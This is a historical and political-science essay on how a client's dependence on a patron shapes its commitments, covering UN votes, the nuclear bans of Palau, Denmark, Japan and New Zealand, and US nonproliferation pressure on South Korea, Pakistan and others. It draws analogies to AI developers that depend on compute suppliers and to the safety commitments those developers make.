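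The Journalist's Resource's *Foreign policy and trade* reports that a 1 percent increase in trade with China was associated with 0.02 percent more agreement with China. A typical increase in how much that trade mattered to the partner was associated with a 12 percent rise in agreement. In The Diplomat's *No Strings Attached?* (2013), Flores-Macías and Kreps cited Angola, whose trade with China equalled 25 percent of its economic output in 2006, as a case where one side needed the other far more. They called the result a "gravitational effect" and allowed that Beijing may never have planned it. Even Costa Rica, which has long promoted human rights, changed its voting. Its leaders may have anticipated China's reaction, or their beliefs may have gradually changed.

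Other researchers, including Robert Ross and Scott Kastner, had found no link between economic ties with China and political agreement. Flores-Macías and Kreps replied that earlier work had focused too narrowly on Southeast Asia and on individual cases. More recently, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study (FPRI 2022) found that Chinese investment and loans both brought African governments closer to China between the 2008 financial crisis and 2013, but only loans did so after Xi Jinping came to power. One possible reason is that a lender can refuse the next loan, whereas an investor can't easily recover money already spent on a mine. Similarly, a supplier may have less influence over a developer through money it has already invested than through computing capacity it has yet to promise.

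### After the 2025 aid cuts

In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, and US aid payments fell by more than half to $32 billion, according to Eco-Business' *After a year of big cuts, where does US aid stand*. If aid buys votes, the cut should have reduced support for Washington. *USAID Cuts Weaken U.S. Influence at the United Nations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that the United States might lose some leverage along with the aid projects.

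On one issue, support for the American position grew instead. Almost every year the General Assembly votes on a resolution against the American embargo on Cuba. In 2024, 187 countries backed the resolution and two opposed it, according to *Resolution Against U.S. Embargo on Cuba Faces Waning Support at UN* (Gomez, 2026). In 2025 the vote was 165 to 7, with 12 abstentions. In October 2026, after a push by American diplomats, it was 130 to 17, with 25 abstentions, according to *US gets more countries to oppose UN resolution condemning its Cuba embargo* (Slodkowski, 2026).

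Few governments openly opposed the resolution. Of the 35 votes it lost in the last year, a net ten went to opposition and 13 to abstention, and the other 12 countries cast no vote. Heraty and Kilby cite 2024 research by Morse and Coggins, who found that weaker states often skip sensitive votes while taking part in others on the same day, though some absences are accidental. An absence lets each side suppose that the missing delegate agreed with it. A developer gets a similar benefit when it keeps a safety promise on paper but finds no occasion to apply it.

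Washington had much less success on another vote that year. In July 2026, only Israel joined it in opposing a declaration on urban development, which passed by 148 to 2, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026). Washington objected, among other things, to a paragraph against unilateral economic sanctions, which is close to the complaint in the Cuba resolution. Lobbying may explain much of the difference between the two votes.

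The Cuba vote does not prove that aid is irrelevant. Germany and Italy, which abstained for the first time in many years, don't depend on American aid, but they do rely on American defence. Poorer governments that had just watched Washington cut aid elsewhere may have become more afraid of losing what they still received. Some governments may have changed their minds about Cuba. No published study appears to have separated these explanations.

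### From cheap votes to costly promises

Patrons tend to choose clients that already suit them, which can make dependence look much more powerful than it is. Kuziemko and Werker's figures give an idea of how large this error can be. In a simple comparison with all other countries, council members appear to have received about 360 percent more American aid. The figure fell to 59 percent once they compared each country with itself and allowed for wider trends. Similarly, a supplier may prefer to invest in developers that already favour fast releases. Comparing the same developer before and after it became dependent is safer than comparing it with an independent rival, though other things will have changed in the meantime.

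A government also gives up little by changing a UN vote. Flores-Macías and Kreps acknowledged that a non-binding vote may be weak evidence of a government's real allegiance. In the inequality p × L > V, the value a government places on its own position (V) is often close to zero, so even a remote risk of losing aid can be enough to change its vote. A developer that believes a safety test will prevent a disaster, or a ruinous lawsuit, has much more reason to resist. The voting studies therefore probably overstate how readily a developer would give way under the same pressure.

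On the other hand, most votes matter little to the patron too, so it seldom applies pressure. A low average can hide strong influence on the few issues where the patron insists. A supplier with billions of dollars at stake in a release date may press harder than Washington does over a routine resolution. The average effect of aid or trade is therefore not an upper limit on a supplier's influence. Records of specific demands, such as Barbara Elias's data on American requests to wartime allies, are better evidence of how strong that influence could be.

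Research on higher-stakes policies is scarcer, and not all of it suggests that patrons make their clients behave worse. Turner (2024), in *Interstate Patronage and Client State Repression*, estimated American patronage of every country from 1946 to 2010 by combining economic, military and political ties. More patronage was associated with better human rights in autocratic clients and worse human rights in democratic ones. A client's institutions can apparently change the direction of a patron's influence as well as its strength.

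These studies suggest that a developer that becomes more dependent on a supplier is somewhat more likely to move towards the supplier's position on issues where the supplier has a clear preference and something to offer or withhold. On other issues, there is little reason to expect its safety commitments to weaken faster than those of less dependent developers. The percentages from the UN studies can't be applied to a promise to pause or delay a model, because governments gave up so little by changing a vote.

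## Client states that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out

Palau, Denmark, Japan and New Zealand all relied on the United States for their defence and announced that they would keep nuclear weapons off their territory. American warships and bombers carried these weapons around the world, and Washington would neither confirm nor deny which ones had them on board. It wanted its clients to tolerate American nuclear weapons, though it generally did not want them to build their own. Keeping the promise could therefore hurt these governments far more than casting a vote at the United Nations. The four cases are the closest historical match to a safety commitment that a patron finds inconvenient.

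The cases run roughly from the most dependent client to the least, though Japan could fairly come before Denmark.

### Palau

Palau is a group of islands east of the Philippines that had about 14,000 people in 1987. The United States had run it since the Second World War, from 1947 as a United Nations trust territory. It was not yet a sovereign state, and it depended on Washington more than an ordinary client state does. According to *Palau, A Challenge to the Rule of Law in Micronesia* (Butler, Edwards and Kirby, 1988), over 60 percent of its workers had government jobs, and the government relied mainly on American subsidies.

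In early 1979 an elected convention drafted a constitution that banned the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear weapons in Palau unless three-quarters of voters approved in a referendum. Palauans knew what American nuclear tests had done to their neighbours in the Marshall Islands. When Palau's chief negotiator invited American comments on the draft, Ambassador Peter Rosenblatt urged the convention to drop the clause. He said it could bar American warships and aircraft from Palauan territory and would create "problems of the utmost gravity", but the convention kept it.

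Palau's legislature then tried to annul the draft, reportedly under American pressure. Voters approved the constitution anyway, rejected a version rewritten to suit the United States, and then approved the original again.

The dispute moved to the Compact of Free Association, the treaty that was to replace American rule. It offered Palau self-government and about $460 million in aid over fifteen years (Slocum, 1990, *The Last Trusteeship*), or roughly $33,000 per inhabitant. In return, the United States would control defence, could take land for bases and could operate nuclear-armed ships and aircraft in the territory. Most voters wanted the compact, but for ten years the vote in favour fell short of the required 75 percent.

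| Date | Question | Yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 1979 | Constitution with the ban | 92% | Not certified, because the legislature had annulled the draft |
| 23 October 1979 | Constitution rewritten to allow American transit | 31% | Failed |
| 9 July 1980 | Constitution with the ban | 78% | Passed; in force from January 1981 |
| 10 February 1983 | Compact | 62.1% | Failed; a separate nuclear question got only 52.9% |
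| 4 September 1984 | Compact | 67.1% | Failed |
| 21 February 1986 | Revised compact | 72.2% | Failed |
| 2 December 1986 | Revised compact | 66.0% | Failed |
| 30 June 1987 | Revised compact | 67.6% | Failed |
| 4 August 1987 | Amendment to let a simple majority approve the compact | 73.3% | Struck down in 1988 |
| 21 August 1987 | Revised compact | 73.0% | Failed once the amendment fell |
| 6 February 1990 | Revised compact | 60.8% | Failed |
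| 4 November 1992 | Amendment to let a simple majority approve the compact | 62.4% | Passed |
| 9 November 1993 | Compact | 68.4% | Passed |

The courts enforced the ban against Palau's government, which declared the compact approved after the first vote and again after the third. In August 1983 a trial court ruled that the first vote had failed because the nuclear question had not received the required 75 percent of the vote.

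The two governments then changed the text. In the 1986 version the United States promised not to use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons in Palau, but kept the right to operate "nuclear capable" ships and aircraft there without saying what they carried. Palau's government argued that the constitution allowed this. The Supreme Court disagreed in September 1986, in an opinion attached to Simon's *Communication from Ms. Anne E. Simon, Staff Attorney, Center for Constitutional Rights* (1986). The judges noted that one dictionary listed 26 meanings of "use". The nuclear powers had long said that they kept nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack, and on that view a ship uses its weapons wherever it carries them. The judges also relied on the Rosenblatt cable and the votes of 1979 and 1980, which showed that both sides had understood the clause to cover passing warships.

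#### The furlough of 1987

After the fifth defeat the conflict turned violent. The government was running out of money, and in July 1987 it sent home about 900 of its 1,331 employees. President Lazarus Salii and other leaders told them that the compact would solve their problems. Many of the employees camped around the legislature and demanded an amendment that would let a simple majority approve the compact. The speaker of the lower house, Santos Olikong, later told the US Congress that he had voted for the two new referendums only because he feared for his life.

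Opponents challenged the amendment in court, and the chief justice withdrew from the case after death threats against him and his family. The plaintiffs dropped their suit, and a group of women filed it again. On 7 September, the night before a hearing, gunmen killed the father of one of the plaintiffs. Two days later the women dropped the suit too, and the judge put on record that intimidation might have been the reason. He let them reopen the case in 1988, and the courts struck down the amendment because the legislature had not followed the constitution's procedure.

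Slocum blames the budget crisis on mismanagement and corruption in Palau, so the furlough was not simply American pressure. One power plant left the country with a $32 million debt and, on strong evidence, brought Salii and other officials $975,000 in bribes. The violence worried the US Congress, which in 1989 added money for a special prosecutor and an auditor. But dependence explains why the workers turned on the ban's defenders. The workers' wages came largely from American subsidies, and the compact promised more. They behaved much like the domestic lobbies that Hirschman described.

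#### How the threshold fell

The US government's own pressure was steadier and less dramatic. After the 1990 defeat, the Interior Department issued an order giving itself more power to intervene in Palau's local decisions. *Micronesia in Review* (1992) lists the failed vote among the reasons for the order, along with pressure from a US senator and doubts about an airport project. Palau's leaders asked for better terms in November 1991, and the State Department's local representative replied that the United States would not favour changes to the compact until Palau had amended its constitution.

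Supporters of the compact collected about 3,300 signatures for an amendment (Shuster 1993, *Micronesia in Review*). President Ngiratkel Etpison tried to call the referendum by executive order, but a court stopped him, and the legislature eventually agreed on a date.

The amendment left the ban in place. The text in Constitute Project's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)* exempts the compact from the 75 percent rule but keeps the rule "in full force and effect for all other purposes". A year later, under the lower threshold, the compact passed with 5,081 votes, only two more than in February 1986, when it had failed.

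Opponents argued in court that the United States had economically coerced Palau. In *Wong v Nakamura* (Ngiraklsong 1994), Palau's Supreme Court dismissed the claim because they had produced no evidence that any voter had given in to coercion, and their lawyer conceded that he could not prove it. The ruling is a fair answer about individual voters in 1993, but it does not settle whether Palauans would have exempted American warships if the aid had not depended on the exemption.

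Palau's voters probably would not have given up the ban otherwise. In the constitutional votes of 1979 and 1980, large majorities chose it even though they knew Washington objected. Many changed their position only when aid and self-government were on the same ballot. Documents also record the American demand, so Palau comes close to meeting all three parts of the standard for erosion through dependence. The main doubt is that the compact also brought self-government, which many Palauans wanted for its own sake.

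The 75 percent rule delayed this result and also changed the terms. The first compact came with an agreement that would have allowed some nuclear substances on the islands, whereas the version that passed prohibited the United States from storing nuclear weapons there. Palau also got the money. In 2008 GAO, the US government's audit office, expected American aid for 1995 to 2009 to exceed $852 million, 48 percent of it direct assistance under the compact.

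### Denmark and Greenland

Denmark was a sovereign state and a founding member of NATO, so it was far freer to refuse than Palau. But it could not have defended itself alone against the Soviet Union, and it had no means of defending Greenland, its vast Arctic territory. Under a 1951 agreement, the United States ran bases there, including Thule in the north-west, which lay on the shortest route for bombers between the two superpowers.

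Washington believed that the 1951 agreement already allowed it to store nuclear weapons at Thule. On 13 November 1957 the American ambassador therefore asked the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, only whether his government wished to be told before any arrived. Five days later Hansen handed him a written reply, which he called informal, personal and highly secret, with one copy for each side (U.S. State Department, 1968). Hansen did not object to the weapons or ask for notice, and the Americans took this as permission.

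Within weeks, Hansen told a NATO meeting that Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil. The U.S. State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks* quotes a Danish general describing this as the first authoritative statement of the policy, so Hansen had secretly allowed an exception before he announced it.

He may not have acted alone. The Danish history *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet: Dansk atomvåbenpolitik 1956–1960* ("The greatest possible flexibility: Danish nuclear weapons policy 1956–1960") found that the ministers who handled national security deceived the rest of the government.

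The Americans acted on the permission almost at once. Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate* has pieced together what they sent to Greenland:

- four nuclear bombs, and fifteen more without their nuclear cores, from February to December 1958
- 48 warheads for anti-aircraft missiles, from December 1959 to July 1965
- air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads, from about 1961 to 1965
- bombs aboard aircraft that flew over Greenland almost daily, from July 1961 to January 1968.

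The flights stopped after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice a few miles from Thule in January 1968. Within hours, Denmark's foreign minister announced that the ban covered Greenland and its airspace, and that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The bomber had been circling above Thule on a secret mission to watch over the base's missile-warning radar, but officials in both countries said that it had entered the area only because of an emergency. The State Department looked for a copy of Hansen's reply, its best defence if the Danes complained, but neither it nor the embassy could find one.

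The official account lasted until the 1990s, when researchers obtained American files under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 1995 the Danish government gave parliament a four-page report that confirmed the flights, blamed Hansen and concluded that the United States had acted in good faith. The foreign minister, Niels Helveg Petersen, told reporters that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland. In July the United States told him by letter that they had been, according to Nuclear Information Project's *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland*. The embarrassed government then commissioned a semi-independent inquiry, which published Hansen's reply in *Greenland During the Cold War*.

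Blaming Hansen was convenient because he had died in 1960. The missile warheads stayed for five years after his death and the flights continued for eight, so his successors either knew about them or did not ask. In June 2025, the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published declassified files on the matter. The Sri Lanka Guardian (2025) reported that the files showed Danish officials defending the ban in public while privately enabling American operations.

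Denmark's promise eroded because it wasn't applied, though its wording never changed. No American threat has come to light. The evidence fits better with Hansen having anticipated American displeasure, because he could avoid a quarrel with Denmark's protector by not answering a question. He may also have agreed that NATO needed the weapons, in which case he was deceiving Danish voters more than he was yielding to Washington. His reply alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

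An AI developer could do something similar by promising to investigate any dangerous use of its models but never asking its supplier how the supplier's customers were using them.

### Japan

In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. The lower house endorsed these three non-nuclear principles in 1971, but parliament never turned them into law. Japan depended on American forces and nuclear weapons to deter two nuclear-armed neighbours, the Soviet Union and China.

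American naval operations conflicted with the third principle. Under arrangements that accompanied the 1960 security treaty, Washington had to consult Tokyo before introducing nuclear weapons into Japan. American officials took "introduce" to mean placing weapons on land, so they did not count port calls by warships carrying nuclear weapons. Japanese ministers told parliament that such visits would count, and that none could have happened because Washington had never asked for consultation. In 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, explained the American interpretation to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira, but the Japanese government did not change its public account.

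Palau's government had tried much the same argument about "use" and "store", but citizens there could challenge it in court. Japan's narrow definition was secret, so nobody outside the two governments could contest it.

Sato also accepted a more explicit exception. He wanted the United States to return Okinawa, which it had governed since the war and where it kept nuclear weapons. In November 1969 he and President Richard Nixon signed a secret minute saying that the United States would remove the weapons before returning the islands, but that Japan would let it bring them back in a great emergency. Okinawa returned to Japan in 1972. This looks more like a trade than a surrender to a threat, as Wagner's model would predict.

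For decades Japanese governments denied that such understandings existed. After the opposition won the 2009 election, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada ordered a search of the files and appointed a panel of scholars under the historian Shinichi Kitaoka. Sato's family meanwhile revealed that he had kept his copy of the minute at home.

The panel reported in March 2010 that the two governments had a tacit understanding about port calls, which it called a secret agreement in a broad sense. It also criticised the dishonest explanations given to the public. It did not put the 1969 minute in the same category, partly because Sato seems never to have passed it on to his successors. That judgement is generous, since the Americans also had a copy and could have expected a later prime minister to honour it.

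The port calls had lost most of their importance by then, because the United States had taken tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s. But the principles are again in question. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had earlier criticised the third principle as unrealistic, declined to assure parliament that a new national security strategy, planned for the end of 2026, would retain them. Dropping the third principle would openly withdraw a promise that earlier governments had not fully applied. That erosion began about half a century earlier, but the published texts do not show it.

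### New Zealand

New Zealand's Labour Party won the 1984 election on a promise to make the country a nuclear-free zone. Many voters wanted this but also wanted to stay in ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty with Australia and the United States. In 1985 the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan* on a visit. The ship could carry nuclear weapons, and Washington would not say whether it did. David Lange's government refused the visit.

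Danish and Japanese governments had avoided finding out what American ships and aircraft were carrying, but Lange's government in New Zealand insisted on knowing, which is why a single destroyer mattered so much. Pentagon officials called port visits to New Zealand militarily unimportant but crucial as a symbol of allied unity, according to The Press's *U.S. takes stronger line on A.N.Z.U.S* (1985). Washington worried that more important allies, above all Japan, might copy the policy, as Te Ara's *United States and New Zealand* explains. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* urged the Reagan administration to withdraw the security guarantee so that other allies would see the policy fail.

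The administration did suspend the guarantee. It reclassified New Zealand as a friend instead of an ally, and military cooperation now needed a special waiver. In 1987 New Zealand's parliament made the policy law. The act bars nuclear-powered ships and forbids New Zealanders to make, acquire or control nuclear weapons, as The Japan Times' *Nuclear-free New Zealand turns 30* (2017) describes.

#### How much New Zealand had to lose

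New Zealand was much less vulnerable than the other three, so its case doesn't show that a determined client can defy its patron at will. It lay far from any likely invader and kept its alliance with Australia. *New Zealand paying for nuclear ban*, an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that defence ties with Australia had improved and that ANZUS had in effect split into two alliances. In terms of the earlier inequality, the chance of a cut-off (p) turned out to be 100 percent, but the loss (L) was small once New Zealand had turned to its best alternative.

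Trade retaliation could have hurt New Zealand more. In 1985 the senior State Department official for East Asia and the Pacific said on New Zealand television that Wellington would lose its "influence and access" in Washington on trade matters. A front-page headline in The Press that month was more direct: *U.S. official warns of economic retaliation* (1985).

Very little economic retaliation followed. Te Ara reports that the United States took a larger share of New Zealand's exports and supplied a larger share of its imports in 1990 than in 1984. American companies also invested in the state businesses that Labour was selling, including the telephone company and the railways. Trade might have grown faster without the dispute, so these figures don't rule out some lost favours, but they show that Washington imposed no economic penalty close to the scale of the military one.

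The military sanctions lasted more than 25 years, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories. Critics in New Zealand complained that the armed forces had lost regular training with the Americans and that the country had become a free rider on its allies' defence spending. The second complaint partly supports the view that New Zealand was not very dependent, since it could free-ride only because others had their own reasons to keep the region safe.

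New Zealanders also valued their policy highly. For a 2010 study, Amy Catalinac interviewed 22 people involved in the dispute and analysed eight years of parliamentary debates. She concluded that a wish for autonomy drove New Zealand's opposition, according to the abstract quoted in Pearls and Irritations. The policy was therefore partly what Hey calls counterdependence.

New Zealand is the only one of the four states whose promise did not weaken. Later governments of both main parties kept the law, and an American destroyer visited in 2016 after the prime minister concluded that it complied.

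### Comparing the four

| Country | Form of the promise | What the United States did | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palau | Constitution, with a 75% threshold | Tied aid and self-government to transit rights | Weakened by an open exemption after ten years |
| Denmark | Government policy | Asked whether the prime minister wished to be informed | Kept in public but not applied in Greenland |
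| Japan | Government policy and a parliamentary resolution | Used a narrower definition and traded Okinawa for an emergency exception | Kept in public but not fully applied |
| New Zealand | Government policy, then a law | Suspended its security guarantee | Kept and applied |

Three of the four countries left their public promise in place after they stopped applying it fully. Danish and Japanese leaders never had to defend abandoning the ban, because they never announced that they had. Palau's constitution still contains its ban, but with an exception for the one country likely to bring nuclear weapons there. So even when a developer's safety framework looks intact, it is worth checking its exceptions and definitions, and whether anyone outside can see how the company applies them.

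The promises did not always erode most where dependence was greatest. Palau was by far the most dependent, yet its ban held for a decade and its government had to weaken it in public. Denmark had more freedom to refuse, but its ban failed in Greenland from the start. The legal form of the promise probably explains much of this difference. Palauans who thought the government was breaking the ban could sue, and several did, at great personal risk. Danes had no comparable way to enforce a policy that their prime minister could set aside in a private note.

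But Palau's legal safeguard could not end the pressure, because the money was still on offer after every failed vote and supporters of the compact had to win only once. A developer that gives an independent board power over its safety rules might face something similar if its need for compute keeps growing. The board could delay a change, make it public and get better terms, but the company's managers could keep returning with the same request.

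New Zealand's parliament passed its anti-nuclear law after the government had already refused the *Buchanan* and lost the American security guarantee, so the law isn't evidence that legally binding a government works either. The law resulted from the government's resolve and, at most, made it harder for later governments to give way.

Publicity had a clearer effect. The nuclear flights over Greenland had continued for more than six years despite the ban, but the bomber crash ended them within days. The United States could do without the flights by then, which made them easier to stop. Publicity might do less for a developer whose supplier needed the forbidden activity more.

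Four cases can't show how often dependence erodes a promise. They are well known partly because each produced a scandal, a lawsuit or a broken alliance. A client that quietly kept its ban with its patron's acceptance, or one whose secret exception never leaked, would have attracted much less attention. Norway and Spain also refused to have nuclear weapons stationed on their soil in peacetime while in NATO, and including them might change the balance between kept and eroded promises.

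The cases also cannot isolate the effect of dependence. New Zealand was less dependent than Japan, but it was also farther from the Soviet Union, and its governing party had campaigned on the ban. Any of these differences might explain why it held out. All four clients had the same patron, which kept the same policy of secrecy about its weapons. A patron that cared less about secrecy might have accepted a public exception in Denmark or an inspection in New Zealand, and the outcomes could have been different.

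## Finding out what the patron itself wants

The United States forced South Korea to honour its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons a few years before it began pressing Palau to relax its nuclear ban. South Korea had just made that promise by ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its president was secretly trying to build a bomb. Both clients depended heavily on Washington, but American pressure strengthened South Korea's promise because it served American policy and weakened Palau's because it obstructed that policy.

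An assessor therefore needs to know what the patron wants before asking whether the client can resist it. This is hard to tell from the patron's statements alone. American governments nearly always said they opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, but they enforced that policy strictly on some clients and let others ignore it.

### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea's President Park Chung-hee started his weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Burr (2017) describes how Gerald Ford's administration found out. Park's government had arranged to buy a small French reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials calculated that it could produce 20 kilograms a year, enough for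 about three Nagasaki-type bombs. In a White House staff memo, *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, Lodal and Elliott warned that North Korea would ask its allies for the same capability.

Park had ratified the NPT in April 1975. Canadian diplomats believed he did so largely because Canada required it before selling him a reactor, so dependence on a supplier had helped create the commitment. The treaty did not forbid a reprocessing plant under international inspection, and Korean officials asked why Japan could have one. In the autumn of 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked South Korea to cancel the plant, and the acting foreign minister refused twice.

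In November, two senior State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), proposed a harder line to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing*. They wanted to warn Seoul that if it kept the plant, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. Washington would also refuse to let Seoul reprocess American fuel, and might reduce future nuclear cooperation. If Seoul cancelled the plant, Washington would offer training, help with making ordinary reactor fuel, and support for a reprocessing plant shared with other countries in the region. Habib and Lord deliberately did not threaten existing fuel contracts or the security relationship.

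Kissinger approved the approach on 2 December. Later that month, his instructions to the embassy, in the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), required Seoul to agree to cancel the plant before American officials would discuss the details of their help. The officials feared that Seoul would otherwise prolong the talks while only postponing the plant.

American defence secretaries apparently went further in person. In *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, Choi (2013) reports that James Schlesinger told Park in August 1975 that breaking the NPT would destroy the alliance, but also that he expected no basic change in American troop levels before 1977. His successor, Donald Rumsfeld, reportedly warned in May 1976 that Washington would review its support for South Korea unless Park gave up the plant. Choi's source for the warning is an interview published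 in 1995, which is weaker evidence than a record from the time.

Canada helped by refusing to sell its reactors without Seoul's assurance that it would not build the plant. The two governments signed an agreement in January 1976, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Yoon's *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes South Korean documents that also date Park's retreat to early 1976, but Choi finds no sign before mid-September that Seoul had cancelled the French contract.

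In between, in August, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the demilitarised zone, and Ford answered with a show of force alongside South Korean troops. Choi believes this reassured Park enough that he gave up the plant. Choi suspects Park had partly been using the programme as a bargaining chip to keep American troops in South Korea. If so, he got much of what he wanted, and the episode was less one-sided than the threats suggest.

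Park tried to revive the programme after Jimmy Carter became president in 1977 and planned to withdraw American ground troops. Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance* that South Korea went on violating nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s. Lodal and Elliott had warned in 1975 that stopping the French deal would leave Park's reasons for wanting a bomb in place. Park wanted a bomb because he doubted American protection, so his patron undermined the restraint it was enforcing when it threatened to leave.

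### Taiwan

Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, but its scientists kept working on ways to obtain plutonium. Some of the early restraint came from within Taiwan. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that in 1967 the physicist Ta-you Wu talked President Chiang Kai-shek out of a Defence Ministry plan to produce plutonium, and that some in the military later called Wu a traitor.

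The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* recounts how Washington secretly confronted Taiwan's government in 1976, 1977 and 1978 over suspected nuclear weapons work. Washington's main leverage was civil nuclear cooperation, which would continue only if that work ended. Taiwan was building American-designed power reactors that needed American fuel.

The Taipei Times (2007) reports that the first confrontation led Taiwan to declare publicly that it had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons. In April 1977, Carter's national security adviser told him that Taiwan had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a "hot laboratory", a shielded facility for handling highly radioactive material. These closures are better evidence of restraint than the declaration, which required very little of Taiwan.

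Even so, American officials were never sure the work had stopped, and Taiwan resumed it in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at the nuclear research institute and CIA informant, left for the United States. American officials then pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to close the main research reactor, and Taiwan shut it down that year.

Taiwan is also a case where the patron's other aims made it stricter. Lanoszka argues that Washington pushed harder against Taiwan's nuclear weapons program because it wanted better relations with China, which a Taiwanese bomb would have wrecked. But the opening to China made Taiwan fear that Washington would abandon it, which gave it more reason to want a bomb.

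### West Germany

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and joined NATO the next year. American protection was not enough to end its interest in the bomb. After press reports that Washington planned large troop withdrawals from Europe, it briefly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues from West Germany's policy between 1954 and 1969 that a security guarantee gives a client something to lose, but the patron may also have to threaten to withdraw it before the client will give up nuclear weapons. On this account, West Germany accepted restraint because it could not defend itself against the Soviet Union and the United States made its protection conditional.

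Lanoszka finds this puzzling, because a client that wants a bomb out of fear of abandonment should want one more when its patron threatens to leave. Gerzhoy's argument can still hold if the client believes that giving up the bomb will secure the patron's protection, since it can then prevent abandonment by complying. A client that expects its patron to leave anyway has no such reason to comply.

Lanoszka also thinks domestic politics explain West Germany's decisions on the NPT better than American threats do. The timing gives this some support, since Willy Brandt's government signed the treaty in November 1969, only weeks after taking office. American pressure may have limited earlier governments' options without causing the final decision.

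### Countries that never started

In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries that sought the means to make nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting. This success is easy to miss because countries with a lot to lose don't give Washington a reason to punish them, so it mostly imposes sanctions on governments that have already decided to endure them.

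Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's Nicholas Miller. Miller's statistical analysis in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policies were in place. He attributes most of the overall decline in new programmes to this deterrent effect.

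A table in Lanoszka's book, based on other scholars' data, allows a rough check. It lists ten countries that first began work on nuclear weapons between 1960 and 1979, seven of which sided with the United States for at least part of the period the table covers. Only Algeria, Romania and Syria first began such work between 1980 and 2012, and all three sided with Moscow. Taiwan was the only American partner to begin work on nuclear weapons after 1980, and it had worked on them before.

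These numbers are small, Lanoszka calls some of the dates debatable, and siding with Washington is not the same as depending on it. The pattern supports Miller, but other changes could also explain it. The main nuclear exporters agreed on stricter rules from 1975, and by 1980 most countries had joined the NPT.

Miller allows one exception to the rule that sanctions come too late. He concludes from case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had not expected sanctions. South Korea fits this well, since Park began his programme before the sanctions laws existed and his officials apparently thought Washington was bluffing.

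Deterrence of this kind, like Finnish self-censorship, leaves very little evidence. If a compute supplier enforced safety rules, the deterrent effect on a developer would also leave very little evidence.

### Pakistan and Israel

American policy towards Pakistan began much as it had with South Korea. Pakistan refused to sign the NPT and was secretly building a plant to enrich uranium. In April 1979 Carter cut off most American aid, as one of the new laws required. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In 1981 the Reagan administration and Congress waived the sanctions and agreed on $3.2 billion in military and economic aid over six years.

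Pakistan now depended far more on American money but did not become more restrained. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan asked Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent, roughly the level power reactors use. Zia agreed, but Pakistan went past the limit and the aid continued.

In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so every year through 1989, despite mounting evidence of a weapons programme. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify and the aid stopped. The end of the Soviet war may not fully explain this, since American officials also believed by then that Pakistan had moved closer to a finished weapon, but strong evidence had not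 stopped the aid while the war lasted.

What Washington would lose by cutting supply (C in the earlier inequality) rose steeply in December 1979 and fell again in 1989. Zaman argues in *Compliance and defiance in patron-client state relationships* that more aid can make a client less compliant when the patron considers its cooperation vital. The client learns that the patron will tolerate defiance to keep the relationship going.

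Israel received similar tolerance. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that American support could be in serious jeopardy unless Israel allowed inspections of its reactor at Dimona. Israel accepted visits but restricted them. Habib and Lord later recalled that Washington had given up the inspections "rather than remain in any way associated" with how Israel used the reactor. In 1969 President Richard Nixon reached a private understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir, under which the United States stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT and Israel kept its weapons untested and unannounced.

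In 2015, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argued that these cases were less exceptional than they look, because Washington first tried to prevent both programmes and then settled for lesser limits, such as a ban on tests. This is a fair correction, since a patron with a more urgent priority may still enforce a weaker version of the commitment.

### Establishing the patron's priorities

The assessor should establish whether the patron opposes the commitment, supports it or does not care before asking whether a client can resist. If the patron supports the commitment, the assessor should also find out whether the patron wants something else more.

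| Patron's position | Likely effect of greater dependence | Example |
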